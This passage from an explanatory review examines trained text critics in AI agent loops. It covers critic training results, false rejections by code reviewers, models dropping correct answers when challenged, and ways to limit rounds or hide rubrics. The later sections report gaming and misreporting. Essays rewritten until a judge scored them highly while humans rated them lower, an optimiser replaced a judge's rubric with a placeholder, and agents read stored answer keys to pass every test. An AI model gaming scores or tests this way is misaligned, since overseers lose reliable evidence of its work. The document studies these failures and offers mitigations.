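Suppose the refund agent proposes €134 during training. The model predicts a summary of what will happen, perhaps that the customer gets her money and the case is closed. The harness then carries out the action in a simulated shop and records the real next state, in which the shop has also refunded a case the customer is keeping. From there, a slowly updated copy of the model predicts that the final records will be wrong and the task will fail. It combines the real step and this prediction into a new summary, and training makes the model more likely to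 predict that summary in the first place:

critic's loss = KL(new summaries ‖ original predictions)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each update needs only one real step, so the method can reuse old episodes.

The model then writes a critique based on its predicted future and revises its action, here to €89. A second loss trains the actor to propose the revised action straight away:

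actor's loss = −ln π(revised action | state)

Training puts the improvement into the agent's weights, so the finished agent could act without calling the critic, unlike in an ordinary critique loop. Bad advice also goes into the weights, because the second loss does not measure whether the revised action was better.

Hong and colleagues trained two models to play 20 Questions and to handle shop requests from τ-bench. They tested the models on 500 cases for each task and on 500 airline requests, a type the models had not trained on. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

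| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B: 20 Questions | Shop | Airline | QwQ-32B: 20 Questions | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with a numerical value critic | 17.2 | 31 | 14 | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| GRPO, without a critic | 18.4 | 32 | 11 | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| Untrained text critic, best of several actions | 25.8 | 25 | 16 | 31.8 | 44 | 31 |
| Trained text critic, best of several actions | 24.2 | 29 | 19 | 31.4 | 51 | 36 |
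| Trained text critic, revised action | 26.0 | 42 | 22 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

The last three rows show that, on shop requests, training the critic added 4 points for the smaller model and 7 for the larger one, and learning from revised actions instead of selected ones added another 13 and 5. In 20 Questions, the untrained critic did as well as the trained one. The method's lead over PPO in the shop was 11 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 4 for QwQ-32B, so it may shrink further with stronger models. The method had no clear advantage on competition maths, where the model takes a single action and there is no future to predict.

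### Other actors and other tasks

If developers can't change the actor's weights, as with most commercial models, they can train only the critic. Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuned Amazon critic is an example. Training the actor as well as the critic added only about one or two points in ACC-Collab, which uses short questions. It added about 13 in Critique-Guided Improvement, perhaps because the tasks take many steps. But an actor that keeps learning also makes new mistakes, so its critic may need retraining, as DeepSeek's verifier did.

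Trained critics can help actors they were not trained with. Gandhi and colleagues' small critics improved six different coding agents. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) reports that a critic can learn the values of actions from inexpensive agents' attempts and then guide more advanced agents. However, that critic is specific to its task.

The evidence for transfer between tasks is thinner. Estornell and colleagues trained and tested each pair on the same kind of question and do not know how it would do on other kinds. Gandhi and colleagues' critic helped only slightly with other programming languages.

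CriticGPT was trained on code but also found faults in other work. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The two groups differ somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. A critique might also persuade a rater to be too harsh.

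Hong and colleagues tested whether the critic itself improves on kinds of requests it wasn't trained on. They had another model convert each critique into a probability of success, then calculated how much of the variation in real outcomes these probabilities explained. A critic that always predicts the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. After training on shop requests only, the QwQ-32B critic's score rose from 0.18 to 0.33 on shop requests and from 0.14 to 0.26 on airline requests. A critic trained to output only a number scored higher on shop requests, at 0.41, but hardly higher on airline requests, at 0.28. With only 100 test conversations, the small difference between the two critics on airline requests could easily be chance.

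## False alarms and work shaped to please the critic

DeepSeekMath-V2 needed a second verifier because the first could earn its reward by inventing faults. When prompted to look for faults, an ordinary model also reports ones that do not exist. The actor must then either ignore the report or change correct work. If the actor keeps revising to satisfy the critic, the critic's scores can rise while the quality of the work stays the same or falls.

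### Correct work marked as wrong

*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on unfinished sequences of tool calls. The latest call was sometimes faulty, and the model had to notice any error before continuing. Weaker models tended to mark correct calls as errors ("over-reflection"). Llama 3 8B scored 56.4% and Ministral 8B 46.2% at telling whether a call was faulty, compared with 78.7% for GPT-4o and 86.1% for Qwen2.5-72B. These scores combine correct and faulty calls, so they do not show how many of the mistakes were false alarms.

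The models also relied heavily on error messages. GPT-4o scored 97.7% at recognising calls to tools that did not exist, but only 23.4% at recognising calls to real tools that were unsuitable, which often run without returning an error.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured false alarms separately. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of over 700 short Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of algorithms with known bugs). Five models read the task and one program and judged, without running the program, whether it met the requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no. Another asked for the verdict and then an explanation. The longest asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the share of correct HumanEval programs that each model rejected.

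| Model | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. The longest prompt led all five to reject more of them, though it also caught more bugs. On MBPP, GPT-4o went from accepting 19 buggy programs to almost none, but from rejecting 184 correct programs to 451.

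This seems compatible with the evidence that judges do better when they reason first, because both of the longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. The explanation therefore couldn't inform the verdict. Apparently, just asking for a fix made a rejection more likely.

In a loop, a false rejection does harm only if the actor then breaks the program. Suppose the actor breaks one in ten of the correct programs that GPT-4o rejects. The loop then corrupts 2.6% of correct programs with the shortest prompt and 7.3% with the longest. If the actor is right 90% of the time, then to break even the loop must repair 24% of the actor's wrong programs with the shortest prompt and 66% with the longest.

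Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reason given. Of these, 48.2% were for a supposed logic error, often without an input that would expose it. Another 14.1% were for failing a requirement that was not in the task. Rejections for style or speed were rare. Some rejections may be defensible, because a task description can allow several readings and the reference program follows only one.

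Even a justified rejection can send the actor in the wrong direction. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, its explanation described the right symptom in 98.2% of cases but the right type of bug in only 59.1%. (GPT-4o also graded these explanations.)

### Failures the harness can reproduce

If a critic claims that a program crashes on an empty list, the harness can run the program on an empty list and discard the claim if it doesn't crash. Jin and Chen tested a version of this check. Whenever a model rejected a program and supplied a fix, their harness ran the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. It overruled the rejection if only the original passed, or if both passed and behaved the same. It upheld the rejection if only the fix passed.

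The share of correct programs that the models rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, averaged over the five models. In most settings, the models also accepted a slightly larger share of the buggy programs. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, that share rose from 0% to 1.8%.

The benefit should be smaller for a working agent, because the filter used the benchmark's own tests. An agent that had such good tests could run them without a critic. Without such tests, the critic has to supply both the failing input and the expected output, and it can get the output wrong, as Reflexion's agent often did in the tests it wrote for MBPP.

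Jin and Chen suggest that the critic should also quote the requirement that the program violates, but they did not test this. Quoting the requirement would probably expose any that the critic had added, though the critic could still misread a real requirement that it quotes.

### Right answers abandoned under challenge

A false alarm is harmless if the actor keeps its correct answer. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested whether models do this in the FlipFlop experiment, described in *Are You Sure?*. A model answered a classification question, and a simulated user challenged the answer without evidence. The model could then confirm or change its answer. If its reply was unclear, the simulated user asked for a final answer.

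Across ten models, seven tasks and five phrasings of the challenge, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Every model became less accurate, with drops ranging from 1.3 points for Cohere's Command-XL to 35.1 for Claude 1.3. The drop depended heavily on the wording, averaging 8.1 points after "Are you sure?" and 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

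All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. It still lost 6.4 points, because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones and because changing a wrong answer didn't always correct it.

Those models are long out of date. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) ran a similar test on newer ones, using 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. The table shows how many answers were right before and after each challenge.

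| Model | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 corrected 6 wrong answers and gave up 72 right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steady when asked that question, but it gave up 93 of its 131 right answers when told that it was wrong. The scoring allowed only "right" and "wrong", so a reply that withdrew an answer without offering another presumably counted as wrong.

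Other tests show large differences between models. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), the researchers attributed answers to physics questions to the model, and users then disputed those answers. GPT-5 mostly avoided both giving in to bad rebuttals and sticking to wrong answers, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano gave in readily.

*SayDo* (2026) covers newer models, but it tests whether they keep refusing hazardous robot tasks, not whether they stick to correct answers. The GPT models, including GPT-6 Astra, never gave way in 1,131 episodes with pushback. When Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a robot continuously, it carried out the original instruction in 2 of 220 episodes but gave way to pushback in another 54.

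*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a challenge does less harm when the model can write a longer reply, so giving the actor room to reason seems to help. A challenge lowers accuracy if the model's initial accuracy is above a break-even baseline of c/(c + γ), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects when challenged and γ is the share of right answers it abandons. With full replies to a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 85.9%, below its baseline of 93.2%, so the challenge helped. OLMo-2 7B's accuracy was 76.6%, slightly above its baseline of 74.2%, but its estimated loss of 1.2 points could easily be chance. Even with full replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

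A harness can also avoid sending challenges that contain no information. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), these make models abandon right answers but do not repair wrong ones. A bare rejection is therefore a poor message to send an actor, unless it comes from a sound verifier that never rejects correct work. Training can help too. Laban and colleagues reduced Mistral 7B's loss of accuracy by 60% by fine-tuning it on artificial conversations containing such challenges.

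A real critic usually gives reasons, unlike most of these simulated users. Good reasons should make the actor more likely to correct a mistake, but a specific and plausible false alarm might be more likely than "Are you sure?" to make it change a correct answer. The rates above are therefore only a rough guide to what happens in a critique loop.

### Higher scores without better work

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can occur within a single conversation, without further training.

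The experiment began with 23 college application essays written by people. The same model played author and judge, with a separate prompt for each role. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, added an overall score, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, three human annotators scored each version using the same rubric. No annotator saw two versions of the same essay from one run.

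With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the rewritten essays much higher than the annotators did, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the later ones. GPT-4's scores were also higher than the human scores, but by less, and the annotators found that its later essays improved.

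Pan and colleagues also varied whether each role could read one or three earlier rounds. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores when author and judge read the same number of rounds, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role read three rounds and the other read one, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of text therefore cannot fully explain the gap, because the two roles together read more when one read three rounds and the other read one than when each read one.

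Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. But the experiment used only 23 essays in each setting, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected when the histories differed.

A copy of the GPT-3.5 judge that saw each essay without the rest of the conversation gave scores close to the human ones. This is encouraging for critics that work in a fresh context, but the copy also gave the author no feedback. If its scores had guided the rewriting, the essays might have drifted towards its errors instead.

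Training against a judge can produce similar results. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the judge was the small model Qwen2.5-3B, and the trained model's replies became long and repetitive. Some offered several alternative lines in parentheses. Adding a reward term based on length led to other tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training, so scoring a sample with a different judge can help reveal the problem.

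*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes cases from production systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get a better score. In one case, reported in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a new prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. However, the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

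In another case, the optimising model was meant to bring a judge's ratings of code closer to human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. It replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the harness filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the harness adopted the placeholder. These are one engineer's reports rather than controlled experiments, but they show that a loop can improve its score without doing the intended task.

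### Keeping the best version and limiting rounds

In Anthropic's work on web page designs, the designs tended to grow more complex from round to round, and the developer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A harness can allow for this by saving every version and returning the best.

Whether picking the highest-scoring version works depends on how accurate the scores are. In the GPT-3.5 essays, the judge's scores stayed high while the human scores fell, so the version the judge scored highest could still have been one of the worse essays. It would be safer to leave the choice to a person or to a critic whose feedback did not shape the work.

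*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) built its benchmark with a loop that wrote 105 scenarios in which stored memories were meant to distort an agent's use of tools. The loop revised each scenario three times and kept the best version. A judge rated the distortion from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 1.86 to 3.37 with the first revision, then to 3.69 with the second and 3.88 with the third. For 61 scenarios (58.1%), however, neither the second nor the third revision scored higher than the better of the original and the first revision.

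Both this loop and the essay experiment suggest stopping after one or two revisions unless there is evidence that further ones help. Neither directly compared different limits on the number of revisions, and the scenario scores came from a model instead of people.

Limiting the number of rounds would do less to stop models from giving way to pushback. In SayDo, models that gave way did so at the first pushback in 74% of cases, so even allowing only one challenge would have prevented only about a quarter of these cases.

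### Hiding the rubric

An actor that can read the grading criteria may follow their wording too closely. Anthropic's criteria included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality", which made the designs look more alike.

One remedy is to tell the actor what the work must do but not how the critic will grade it. In *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), agents build video games from a written specification of the rules, goals and visual style. A judge then scores recordings of the game against a hidden rubric, which breaks the specification down into observable requirements. The benchmark shows that the rubric can be hidden, but does not measure whether hiding it leads to better games.

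The case for hiding the answers themselves is stronger. In one of Wahi's systems, agents found stored answer keys in their working environment and passed 100% of the tests, although their real success rate was 68%. His later design runs agents in an environment without such files. It also includes test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

Hiding too much can make the work worse, as Self-Refine's unclear first prompt did in the task with the given concepts.

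Each critique also reveals something about what the critic rewards, even if the rubric is hidden. Wahi's system keeps earlier objections in the optimising model's context while it retries a rejected change, and he warns that the retries can then converge on what satisfies the grader instead of on the task. He limits retries to three and lets mechanical checks overrule the grader's approval. A final review against criteria that were never used in the loop would avoid this problem.

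### Checking scores against people and results

None of these measures shows whether the critic's scores still reflect quality, so some scores need to be compared with human judgments. The sample should include work from late rounds. In the essay experiment, GPT-3.5's scores diverged from the human ones only after the rewriting began, so checking only the original essays would have made GPT-3.5 look like a reasonable judge. The annotators should not know which round a version comes from, because they may expect later versions to be better.

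A verifiable task outcome can replace some of the human work. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) proposes this for a model that writes the rubrics for its own subtasks. If training rewarded the rubrics only through the final result of the whole task, the model's rubrics and solutions could adapt to each other, and scores could rise without the work improving. The method instead runs several attempts at the same subtask, checks which succeeded, and rewards rubrics that rank the successes above the failures.

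Human judgments are expensive, and developers are tempted to have a model supply some of them. Wahi's code-quality benchmark has 54 sets of source files, but engineers scored only 15. A model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39, so agreement with the benchmark is mostly agreement with another model. Human labels can also be corrupted after people write them. In Wahi's compliance system, the software that loaded the reviewers' decisions reversed some of them, and the optimising model deleted correct rules from the prompt to match a reversed label.
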